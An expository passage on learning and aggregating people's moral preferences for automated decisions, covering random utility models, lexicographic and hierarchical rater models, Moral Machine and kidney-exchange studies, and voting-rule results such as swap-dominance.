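Educational testers have long faced a version of this problem. Students who sit an exam in different years answer different questions, so a higher average mark could mean better students or an easier exam. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes three ways to collect data that separate the two. The same students can take both versions, randomly formed groups can take one version each, or groups that may differ in ability can take different versions that share some questions, which is called *common-item linking*.

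In Kolen's example of the last method, group A averages 72 out of 100 on one version of an exam and group B averages 77 on another. Twenty questions appear in both versions, and group A gets 65% of these right and group B 75%. Group B scores ten points higher on the shared questions but only five points higher overall, which suggests that its version was about five points harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning is greatly simplified and that a proper method could even reverse the conclusion.

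*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) still treats random groups and linked groups as separate designs. If its assignment was random, the Life Jacket survey combines the two designs. Each three-passenger scenario corresponds to a version of the exam, and the Titanic scenario is the common question.

One common question gives little information for comparing two groups. Kolen recommends that the common questions form a "mini version" of the whole test, and gives an example of what happens when they don't. Group A gets 70% of one type of question right and 80% of another, and group B does the reverse. On an exam with equal numbers of both types, each group scores 75%. But if three-quarters of the common questions are of the first type, group A scores 72.5% on them and group B 77.5%, so B wrongly appears stronger. The Titanic scenario has this flaw in an extreme form. Because its passengers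 have equal health and survival chances, two groups could rank them identically and still disagree completely about whether to save the healthiest person or the one who gains most from the jacket.

In a moral survey, shared scenarios are better used to check whether groups are comparable than to correct their results. It makes sense to adjust a group's exam marks for its ability because exam questions have correct answers. But a group that puts children first is no more able than one that doesn't, and adjusting its vote would replace its members' choices with an estimate of what other people would have chosen.

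A simple change would make that check stronger. Testers often form random groups by handing out test versions in rotation, so that neighbouring students get different ones. A survey could assign its 28 scenarios the same way, giving the first scenario to the first person who arrives, the second to the next, and starting again with the twenty-ninth person. Each group would then be spread over the whole period of the survey.

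The survey could also give every scenario to two groups. Group 1 would answer scenarios 1 and 2, group 2 would answer scenarios 2 and 3, and so on, with group 28 answering scenarios 28 and 1. About 48 raters would then answer each scenario, enough to find a 60–40 majority 92% of the time, and researchers could compare the two groups' results directly. The extra shared scenario would replace one of the three random ones of the same size, so raters would have no more work, but the individual models would have 18 pairs per rater to learn from instead of 21.

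## Fitting a model of each rater

Most researchers represent each rater with a *random utility model*, which gives each alternative a value based on its features, adds random noise, and assumes the rater picks the alternative with the highest total. The noise stands for everything else that affects the choice, including carelessness and changes of mind.

### Values plus noise

In the simplest version, the value of an alternative x is a weighted sum of its d features:

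β·x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d

Each rater has their own weights β. When a rater compares x with z, the probability of choosing x depends only on β·(x − z), the difference between the values β·x and β·z.

The *Thurstone-Mosteller* model, which Noothigattu and colleagues use, assumes normally distributed noise. If the noise on each alternative has a variance of ½, the difference has a variance of 1, and

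P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The *Bradley-Terry* model is its logistic counterpart:

P(x over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(x − z)))

This formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. Fitting the formula amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the alternatives.

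The *Plackett-Luce* model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of three or more. The rater fills first place with a probability proportional to e^(β·x), then fills second place from the remaining alternatives in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have the values a, b and c, then

P(A, then B, then C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c)

Suppose e^a, e^b and e^c are 3, 2 and 1. Plackett-Luce then gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities instead would give 3/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.30, which is too low because some of the probability goes to cycles, which aren't valid rankings. Plackett-Luce also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the odds of A over B are 3 to 2 with or without C. It therefore cannot reproduce the effect of a decoy.

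The weights are easy to misread. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that someone who prefers a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9 does not necessarily value the young patient nine times as highly. The weights also depend on how consistent the rater is. If two raters have the same priorities but one answers less consistently, that rater's weights will all be smaller.

### One likelihood by hand

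Suppose a model has two features, youth in decades and the survival chance added by the jacket in tens of points. A rater answers three scenarios:

1. The rater saves someone 20 years younger whose gain is 10 points smaller, so x − z = (2, −1).
2. The rater saves someone 10 years older whose gain is 20 points larger, so x − z = (−1, 2).
3. The rater saves someone 5 years older whose gain is 5 points smaller, so x − z = (−0.5, −0.5).

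The third answer may be a slip, or it may reflect a feature that the model lacks. The *likelihood* of a set of weights is the probability they give to all three answers together. With F for the Bradley-Terry formula, it is

L(β) = F(2β₁ − β₂) × F(−β₁ + 2β₂) × F(−0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂)

*Maximum likelihood* estimation picks the weights that maximize this product. Swapping β₁ and β₂ leaves the product unchanged, and its logarithm has a single peak, so the two weights must be equal at that peak. If both equal t, then L = F(t)² × F(−t). With p = F(t), this is p²(1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3. Both weights are then ln 2, or about 0.69, and the likelihood is 4/27. Thurstone-Mosteller gives the same three probabilities with weights of 0.43, so weights from the two models are not on the same scale.

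| Both weights | Probability of answers 1 and 2, each | Probability of answer 3 | Likelihood | Likelihood if answer 3 were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.148 | 0.296 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.092 | 0.683 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.980 |

The last column shows the result if the rater makes the more obvious choice in the third scenario. Positive weights now fit all three answers, and larger weights always fit them better. The likelihood approaches 1 but never reaches it, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution.

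### More weights than answers

This happens for most voters in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues had an average of only 14 comparisons per voter to fit a model with 23 features. Fourteen comparisons give 14 equations of the form β·(x − z) = 1 with 23 unknowns. Unless some of the differences x − z are linear combinations of others, the equations have infinitely many solutions. Each solution gives every one of the voter's answers a probability of Φ(1), or 84%, and tripling the weights raises that probability to 99.9%.

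A β of this kind would fit 14 coin tosses just as well, so finding one doesn't show that the voter has any priorities. Because the log-likelihood that Noothigattu and colleagues maximise has no penalty for large weights, the fitted weights for such a voter depend on where the software starts and when it stops. This is awkward because the method's next step averages those weights.

They used a simulation with 20 artificial voters and 10 features to test whether the learned models picked the same Borda winner from five alternatives as the true models. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Even 30 comparisons per voter is three per feature, compared with 0.6 in the real data.

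The Life Jacket raters are better off, with 21 training pairs each for seven features. If a rater answered 21 independent pairs by coin toss, some β would still fit every answer about 6% of the time. Perfect fits will be more common among real raters, whose answers follow a pattern.

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty such as λ(β₁² + β₂²) from the log-likelihood. In the example with the third answer reversed, λ = 0.1 brings both weights to 1.44 and gives each answer a probability of 0.81. The penalty has the same effect as assuming in advance that each weight is probably near zero, so that the rater probably cares little about either feature. That is an odd assumption about age if nearly everyone else in the survey favours the young.

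### Borrowing from the other raters

Kim and colleagues replace zero with the group's average. In their *hierarchical model*, rater i's weights come from a normal distribution that the whole group shares:

w_i ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

The model estimates the group's average weights w_group, the covariance matrix Σ, and every rater's own weights at the same time. The diagonal of Σ measures how much raters differ on each feature. The other entries measure how pairs of weights vary together across raters, so if people who favour infants also tend to favour pregnant women, a rater's answer about an infant helps estimate both of those weights for that rater.

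For a single weight the principle reduces to an average weighted by precision. Suppose the group's mean weight for youth is 1 and individual weights vary around it with a variance of 0.25. One rater's own answers point to a weight of 3, with an error variance of 1. The combined estimate is

(1/0.25 + 3/1) / (1/0.25 + 1/1) = 7/5 = 1.4

The rater's few answers move the estimate only slightly away from the group's. This normally improves predictions, but it can misrepresent dissenters. If another rater's answers alone give an estimate of −3, a strong preference for saving the old, the same formula gives (4 − 3)/5 = 0.2, and the model predicts that this rater leans slightly towards the young. With ten times as much information from that rater, the estimate would be about −1.9. A hierarchical model therefore needs the most data for the people who differ most from the group. If the models' predictions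 are then counted as votes, the majority's preferences may partly replace those of a minority that gave few answers.

Kim and colleagues also reduce the number of weights. A table of zeros and ones translates 24 recorded quantities, such as the number of female doctors, into 18 abstract features, such as "female" and "doctor". To test the model they took 10,000 respondents and drew samples of 4 to 128 people. They compared it with three simpler models:

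| Model | Weights | What its gap to the next model measures |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | one set for everybody, on the characters | the gain from abstract features |
| Benchmark 2 | one set for everybody, on abstract features | the gain from individual weights |
| Hierarchical model | individual, from a shared distribution | |
| Benchmark 3 | individual, each rater separate | the gain from the shared distribution |

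The third benchmark's gap is also measured against the hierarchical model. As the samples grew, the hierarchical model predicted each person's last five answers more accurately, while the separate models' accuracy stayed level because other people's answers cannot affect them. The hierarchical model predicted better than the benchmarks, so people differ, but their answers still help to predict one another's. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving percentages, which makes the gains hard to compare with those in other studies.

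Across 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American respondents, people answered more slowly when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50% than when it was far from 50%. The model never used response times, so this is some independent evidence that it captures which dilemmas people find hard.

### Deciding by one feature at a time

All these models let a large advantage on one feature outweigh small disadvantages on others, but a *lexicographic model* does not. It puts the features in order and gives each a direction, such as "youngest first". The rater saves whichever passenger does better on the first feature, and considers the second only if the two are equal. "Women and children first" is a rule of this kind.

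Mohsin and colleagues give an example in which age comes first and number of dependents second. Age falls into three bands: child, middle-aged and old. A middle-aged man with three dependents and a middle-aged woman with two are equal on age, so the man gets the jacket because he has more dependents, whatever their health, income or chances of survival. Without the bands, two people would rarely be equal on age, so the remaining features would rarely matter.

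Seven features can stand in 7! = 5,040 orders, and each has two possible directions, so there are 5,040 × 2⁷ = 645,120 models. A computer can try them all for every rater. With more features this soon becomes impractical, because finding the best model from noisy answers is an NP-complete problem, one for which nobody knows a fast general method. Mohsin and colleagues therefore also wrote a randomised learning algorithm, which starts with all of a rater's pairs and works as follows:

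1. For each feature and direction, find the pairs in which the passengers differ on the feature, and calculate the share in which the rater's choice fits the direction.
2. Pick a feature and direction at random, with a probability proportional to that share, and add it to the end of the order.
3. Remove the feature, and remove the pairs that it explains.
4. Repeat until no features or no pairs remain.

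They run this many times and keep the model that fits the rater's answers best.

The algorithm is less greedy than it sounds, because it orders the features at random. If a rater saved the younger person in 15 of the 20 pairs that differ on age, "youngest first" scores 0.75 and "oldest first" scores 0.25. The scores for a feature's two directions add up to 1, so every remaining feature has the same chance of selection in step 2. A rater's answers influence the directions within a run, but only the comparison between runs favours a good order. A smaller flaw is that step 3 keeps the pairs that the chosen feature gets wrong, which affect later choices even though no lower feature can correct them. With only seven features, the repeated runs make up for most of both problems, and the resulting models fit 78.2% of the answers, against 79.8% for the exhaustive search.

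Mohsin and colleagues compared their algorithm with four other methods, fitting a separate model to each rater every time:

| Method | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.64 |

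The lexicographic test score comes from *five-fold cross-validation*, which splits a rater's pairs into five parts, fits the model to four and predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test. If pairs from the same ranking ended up in different parts, the score slightly overstates how well the model predicts.

The networks' extra flexibility served almost entirely to fit noise. The larger network beat the lexicographic model by 12 points on the training data but by only two on the test data. Mohsin and colleagues describe the lexicographic model's performance as comparable to that of the others. That is fair given how small the gap is, although a deficit of two or three points over 20,190 pairs is probably more than chance. All five methods model each rater in isolation. A hierarchical model like that of Kim and colleagues is the obvious one to add, and it might well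 do better than any of them.

### Do people decide lexicographically?

The 79.8% fit comes from the best of 645,120 models, selected using the same 30 pairs it is scored on. Mohsin and colleagues take the fit as a sign that people may really decide this way, because it is far better than a random classifier, which would be right half the time. A random classifier is the wrong comparison for a model selected like this.

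We can estimate how well such a search would fit a rater who tossed a coin for every pair. We assume that two passengers differ on any given feature 70% of the time, which is about right if age and survival chances fall into bands as in Mohsin and colleagues' example. The first feature then decides about 21 of the 30 pairs. The best of the seven features, taken in its better direction, agrees with 14.4 of those 21 coin tosses on average. A second feature decides about 6 of the remaining 9 pairs, and the best of the six left agrees with about 5. The search can match nearly all of the last 3 pairs because five features are still available. The total is about 22 of 30, or 74%, even though the answers reflect no priorities. The exhaustive search would do at least as well, because the model built by picking the best feature at each step is among those it tries.

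A fit of 79.8% is weak evidence when compared with the rough benchmark of 74%. Replacing each rater's answers with random ones and rerunning the same search would be an easy way to get an exact benchmark. The test accuracy of 62% doesn't need this correction, because if raters had answered at random, any model would predict only about half of the answers it had not seen. This accuracy shows that the raters had priorities and that a lexicographic model captures some of them.

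It does not show that the raters went through the features one at a time, because a weighted sum can produce exactly the same choices. If each feature has only two values and the weights are 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, every weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, so the highest-weighted feature on which two passengers differ decides the choice. To separate the two theories, researchers would need pairs in which one passenger is better on the rater's top feature and the other is better on everything else. A lexicographic rater would choose the first passenger, while many raters who weigh features against each other would choose the second. Random scenarios seldom produce such pairs, but researchers could add a few to a survey once they had a first estimate of each rater's top feature.

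### Stated and inferred importance

Mohsin and colleagues used *Kendall's tau* to compare how each rater ranked the features by importance score with how that rater's best lexicographic model ordered them. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs on which two orders agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.37, which means that the two orders agreed, on average, on about 14 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven features.

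On average, raters gave gender and income low scores, yet many of the best-fitting models put them ahead of survival chances. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that people's stated priorities don't fully match their choices, and suggest that raters overlooked survival chances when looking at actual passengers.

That may be so, but the inferred order is itself unreliable. By the estimate above, the first two features in a model decide about 27 of the 30 pairs, leaving only about three to determine the order of the other five features. Much of that order is therefore arbitrary, which pulls tau towards zero even if the raters reported their priorities perfectly.

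The search also favours features with few values, such as gender, with two, and income, with three, because an early feature that often ties leaves more pairs for later features to fit. Suppose again that a rater chooses by tossing a coin. A single feature that decides all 30 pairs will, in its better direction, agree with 17.2 of the choices on average. If gender comes first and decides 15 pairs, and another feature decides the other 15, the two together will agree with 18.1 on average, each in its better direction.

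Mohsin and colleagues also built lexicographic models from the stated scores, trying the possible directions, and these models fitted 65.2% of the answers. If they kept the best directions for each rater, such models would fit about 63% of the coin-tossing rater's answers. The priorities people stated therefore did little to explain their choices, at least in a lexicographic model. A weighted sum based on the same scores might do better.

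### Following the steps of a decision

People may simplify what they see without going as far as a lexicographic rule. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, divide a choice into two stages. The decision-maker first edits each feature, perhaps by ignoring it or by reducing the number of dependents to "some" or "none", and then compares the edited features. In their basic model,

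P(x over z) = σ( Σ [h_i(x_i) − h_i(z_i)] )

Here h_i is the editing function for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total difference into a probability. If every h_i is a straight line, this is the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone-Mosteller model, depending on σ. If h_i jumps at some value and is flat elsewhere, it describes a threshold. A more general version lets the editing of one feature depend on the value of another.

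Cousins and colleagues derive this form from four assumptions. First, the order in which the options appear does not matter. Second, the probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z determine the probability of choosing x over z. Third, the effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both at once. The fourth is a technical condition that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair of options. They note that real choices sometimes violate the first two, so the model may be a better description of how people would like to decide than of how they actually do.

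They tested it on choices between pairs of kidney patients, made by 15 people in one study and 40 in another. The patients in the first study differed in dependents, years of life gained, alcohol consumption and crimes committed. Those in the second differed in years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity, among other things. They trained each person's model on 70% of the answers and used it to predict the rest. A third dataset came from five simulated decision-makers whose rules Cousins and colleagues had taken from interviews with real people.

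| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices no better than logistic regression, since the one-point difference is well within the variation between participants. It was clearly more accurate only for decision-makers designed to use thresholds. The accuracies are much higher than in the Life Jacket survey, but the two tasks differ in too many ways, including the number of features, to say why.

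The advantage of the two-stage model is what a reader can learn from it. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years. The fitted editing functions showed both thresholds, while logistic regression can only fit a straight line to each feature. For one real participant, the model suggested that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. Its accuracy for this person was 0.78, against 0.76 for logistic regression. Nobody knows whether the participant thought this way. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies have yet to test how well people understand and trust such models.

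Other evidence favours nonlinear models. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that Cohen and Ahn (2016) fitted many linear and nonlinear models to answers in moral dilemmas and found that exponential functions often fitted best. The paper lists the wrong functional form and unstable early answers among the obstacles to modelling a person's moral preferences.

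Researchers can also show people their own models. *From Weights to Words* (2026) fitted preference models to 450 people's answers in moral dilemmas, then showed each person summaries of two competing models. Each summary listed the five considerations with the most positive weights and the five with the most negative. Participants also judged the models' predictions on pairs where the models disagreed. The model built with the paper's method of putting weights into words was more accurate than the baseline in *leave-one-out* tests, which fit a model to all but one of a person's answers and then predict the remaining one.

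### Finding what a simple model misses

With enough data, a flexible model can help a researcher who prefers simple models find the features they lack. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, worked with 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted one set of weights to everybody and did not model individuals.

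Their simple model adds up a value for each character, with penalties for groups that are crossing illegally or that the car can save only by swerving. It has 22 weights and correctly predicted 75.6% of the decisions left out of its training data. A neural network with more than 3,000 weights reached 76.8%. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that networks overtook the simple model only after training on about 100,000 decisions.

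The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest errors, but in a dataset with millions of different dilemmas many of these are flukes. Let f be the true probability of a choice, g the simple model's prediction and y = f + ε the observed result, where the noise ε has variance σ². The expected squared error is then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the simple model's real error, and the second is noise that no model could predict. *Scientific regret minimization* replaces y with the neural network's prediction, so that the comparison counts only the simple model's avoidable errors. This works once the network's errors add less to the comparison than the noise did. Agrawal and colleagues assume that this condition is met when the network predicts better than the simple model.

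The largest error measured against the raw data shows why this helps. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of respondents chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% figure is almost certainly a data error.

The earlier paper describes one of the cases where the two models differed most. A pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. The simple model predicted that 41% of respondents would save the woman, because the penalties for swerving and for breaking the law outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. The network predicted 80%, and the real figure was 78%. Respondents seem to treat the choice between humans and animals as a matter of principle,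 which a model that adds up values does not capture.

Agrawal and colleagues added terms for this principle and the other five contrasts built into the Moral Machine, then repeated the comparison three times and added further contrasts and interactions. The simple model's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.0%, 76.4% and then 76.8%, equal to the network's. Readers can still check what each term in the model means.

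Searching for patterns in this way can turn up accidents, so they tested three of their findings in preregistered experiments, for which they recruited 2,086 people:

- Respondents saved criminals from being hit in place of a dog less often than they saved other people, by 11 to 28 percentage points. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
- They were more lenient towards children crossing illegally on their own than towards children crossing with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of eight comparisons that should have shown no difference showed none.
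- When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man or a large person, they treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. A woman or an athlete in the same position got the benefit of the doubt. All eight predictions held.

Accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, and little further gain was possible. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the ceiling at 80.4%, the accuracy of a table that predicts the majority's choice in each dilemma. That estimate is too high, because the table is tested on the same answers used to build it.

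The ceiling applies to models that make the same prediction for everyone. Models of individual raters could exceed it by using the new terms to predict who will disagree with the majority. But each new term, such as one for humans versus animals, adds a weight to estimate from the same 13 or 14 answers per rater, so these models can estimate the added weights reliably only if they also use data from the rest of the group.

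## Averaging the raters into one model

The simplest aggregate model is a single set of weights for the whole group. Researchers can fit one model to everybody's answers, or fit a model to each rater and average the weights. The two methods can pick different winning alternatives for the same raters, because a pooled fit depends on how often raters choose each alternative, while an average also depends on how large each rater's weights are.

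### Eight kidney patients

Many people who need a kidney know a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. In a *kidney exchange*, two such pairs can swap donors, so that each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that saves the most patients, and several sets may tie. For example, one patient may have blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with only one of the other two, so somebody has to decide which type B patient gets a kidney.

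Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral judgments to break such ties. They first asked 100 people online which properties of a patient an allocation policy should consider. The four most common answers were age (80 people), behaviour that affects health (53), other aspects of health (44) and dependents (18). The figure for age is probably too high, because the question gave age as an example.

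Freedman and colleagues gave each of the top three features two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values give eight possible profiles, which form 28 pairs. Another 289 raters each answered all 28 pairs, for 8,092 comparisons.

Freedman and colleagues then fitted one Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons, ignoring who had made them. Each profile i gets a positive score p_i, and

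P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula from earlier, with p_i equal to e raised to the profile's value. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the highest score is set to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no problems | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | no problems | 63.2% | 0.103 |
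| 70 | rare | no problems | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | no problems | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients that any set of swaps can save. Among the sets that save that many, it then picks the one with the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues thought it would be inappropriate to let the scores justify saving fewer people, since they had not asked raters to compare different numbers of patients.

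In simulations of five years of daily matching, the exchange found a match for about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

### Nine times as likely, nine times as valuable?

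According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the method's main limitation is that it uses these scores as weights. A probability of 0.9 means the preferred patient's score is nine times the other's, but raters don't necessarily value that patient nine times as much. In pooled data, it may mean only that nine in ten raters slightly prefer that patient. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their top two profiles, whose scores differ by a factor of more than four.

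The size of the gaps between scores matters when the algorithm adds them up. Suppose it can save either one patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, or two patients with the second-best profile. The fitted scores total 1.003 for the first pair and 0.473 for the second, so it saves the first pair. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that keep the order of the profiles but fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.993. The totals are then 1.993 and 1.998, so it saves the second pair.

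In their simulations, the two sets of weights led to nearly the same proportions of matches for every profile. They conclude that the order of the profiles matters but the exact weights hardly do. This is reassuring when the weights are used to break ties in an exchange like the simulated one, but the conclusion would not hold for a policy that weighed one patient against two.

### Why a pooled fit counts wins

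In the table, the scores follow the same order as the shares of comparisons won. This always happens when raters compare every pair equally often and each alternative has its own score.

To see why, let u_i be the logarithm of p_i, let n be the number of raters who compare each pair, and let W_i be the total number of comparisons that i wins. F is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The likelihood is highest when each alternative's actual wins equal its expected wins:

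W_i = n × Σ (over all j other than i) F(u_i − u_j)

The kidney scores satisfy this. The top profile's seven predicted probabilities of winning add up to 6.58, and 6.58 / 7 is 94.0%. Now add n/2 to both sides, as if i had also faced itself and won half the time:

W_i + n/2 = n × Σ (over all j) F(u_i − u_j)

The sum on the right now has the same form for every alternative, and it grows as u_i grows. An alternative with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

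A rater whose answers contain no cycles gives each alternative one win for every alternative ranked below it, which is how the Borda count awards points. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of this kind and trace the equation for expected wins to the mathematician Zermelo. In effect, the pooled fit is a Borda election among the eight profiles, although Noothigattu and colleagues wrote of the kidney study that "voting does not take place" in it.

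It therefore shares the weaknesses of the Borda count. For the five life jacket raters, a pooled fit would put B first, but it would put A first if the survey left out C. The order of the people in danger can depend on who else the researchers included in the survey.

The link to the Borda count no longer holds when the model works with features instead of giving each alternative its own score. Suppose every rater puts a 20-year-old first, a 10-year-old second and a 70-year-old last. A model with a single weight for age must always favour the younger person or always favour the older one. The two comparisons with the 70-year-old involve much larger age gaps than the comparison between the 10-year-old and the 20-year-old, so the fit favours the young and puts the 10-year-old first, which no rater did. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, with many common fitting methods,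 a model that is linear in the features can reverse even a unanimous preference.

### Strong and weak preferences in pooled data

Averaging counts each choice the same, whether the rater cares a great deal or hardly at all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and is trained on people's preferences between replies. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, the information determines whether they can afford college. A single model fitted to everyone's choices ranks replies without the information higher, although including it would do more good on average.

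Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled fit orders alternatives by their average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every alternative. That assumption is plausible for slips of attention but less so for moral disagreement, which tends to concentrate on particular kinds of alternatives, such as heavy drinkers or the very old. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order by average value, however much data it has.

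They don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more, even though the minority in the college example has a good claim. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Averaging the weights of individual models carries that danger.

### How Noothigattu and colleagues average the voters

Noothigattu and colleagues first fit a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each voter, which gives a vector of weights β_i for voter i. They then take the mean over all N voters:

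β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

The car calculates β̄·x for every available outcome x and picks the outcome with the highest value. The averaging happens in advance because a car with failed brakes has no time to evaluate 1.3 million separate models.

Ideally, the summary model would produce the same mix of rankings as all the voters' models together, for any set of alternatives. Noothigattu and colleagues found no simple way to calculate such a model, so they match the distributions of the alternatives' values instead. They measure the mismatch with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.

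In voter i's model, the value of x is normally distributed with mean β_i·x and variance ½. The average of N such independent values is also normal, with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N). Its divergence from a summary model with weights β is

constant + (β̄·x − β·x)²

The square vanishes when β = β̄, whatever x is, so the mean of the weights is the best choice by this measure.

The argument is correct, but it shows only that β̄ gives the best single model of this kind, which can still describe the raters poorly. Suppose three raters' models give x mean values of 1, 1 and −5. The averaged model gives it −1, which is not close to any rater's value. If we compare the summary model with the full distribution of the three raters' values instead of with their average, β̄ is still the best choice, because for any distribution with mean m and variance v, the part of the divergence that depends on β is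 still (m − β·x)². But v is 8.5 in this case, and the summary model has a variance of only 0.5.

### Swap-dominance

Averaging does not settle which voting rule to apply to the model's rankings, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice hardly matters. Their proof relies on a relation between two alternatives that they call *swap-dominance*. An alternative a swap-dominates b if every ranking that puts a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged.

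The Plackett-Luce example from the previous section, in which A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, satisfies this definition:

| Ranking with A above B | Probability | Ranking after the swap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33% | B, A, C | 25% |
| A, C, B | 17% | B, C, A | 8% |
| C, A, B | 10% | C, B, A | 7% |

The left-hand ranking is more probable in every row, so A swap-dominates B. Among the five life jacket raters, neither A nor B swap-dominates the other. Three raters hold the ranking A, B, C and nobody holds B, A, C, which favours A. But two raters hold B, C, A and nobody holds A, C, B, which favours B.

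The theorem covers every voting rule that is *anonymous*, *neutral* and *monotonic*. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which vote, and a neutral rule treats all alternatives alike. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winner up in some rankings cannot make it lose or turn a losing alternative into a winner. Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules have all three properties. By the theorem, if the rankings come from a single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model, the alternative with the highest average utility wins outright or ties for first place under every such rule.

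The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose a has a higher average utility than b, and consider two possible values, one high and one low. The model makes it more likely that a gets the high value and b the low one than the reverse. With normal noise, the logarithms of the two probability densities differ by 2(u₁ − u₂)(μ_a − μ_b), where u₁ and u₂ are the high and low values and μ_a and μ_b the averages. Neither factor in brackets is negative. Adding up over all the values that produce a given ranking shows that a swap-dominates b.
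2. Now suppose that some rule with the three properties elects b but not a. For each ranking with a above b, take the surplus of voters who hold it over those who hold its swapped version. In the surplus rankings, move b up to just below a. By monotonicity, b still wins and a still loses. Then move a down to where b used to be, and a still loses. The result is the original set of rankings with the names a and b exchanged, so a neutral rule must now elect a. This is a contradiction.
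3. The alternative with the highest average utility swap-dominates all the others. If it lost, step 2 would rule out every other winner too, but a rule has to elect someone.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that removing losing alternatives never changes the Borda winner when the rankings come from such a model. C's presence on the plane would therefore no longer affect whether B gets the jacket.

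*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the agreement to eight rules based on head-to-head majorities and to other kinds of noise, including Poisson and gamma distributions. The three researchers see the agreement as a reason for a designer to trust the choice, since the designer can cite the good properties of all these rules.

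### Agreement by assumption

That reason is weaker than it looks, because the theorem is about the averaged model's rankings, not the raters' own. A single Thurstone-Mosteller model gives each alternative one average utility, with random noise around it. Applied to a group, it describes people who share the same priorities and differ only by chance, so we should expect voting rules to agree about such a group.

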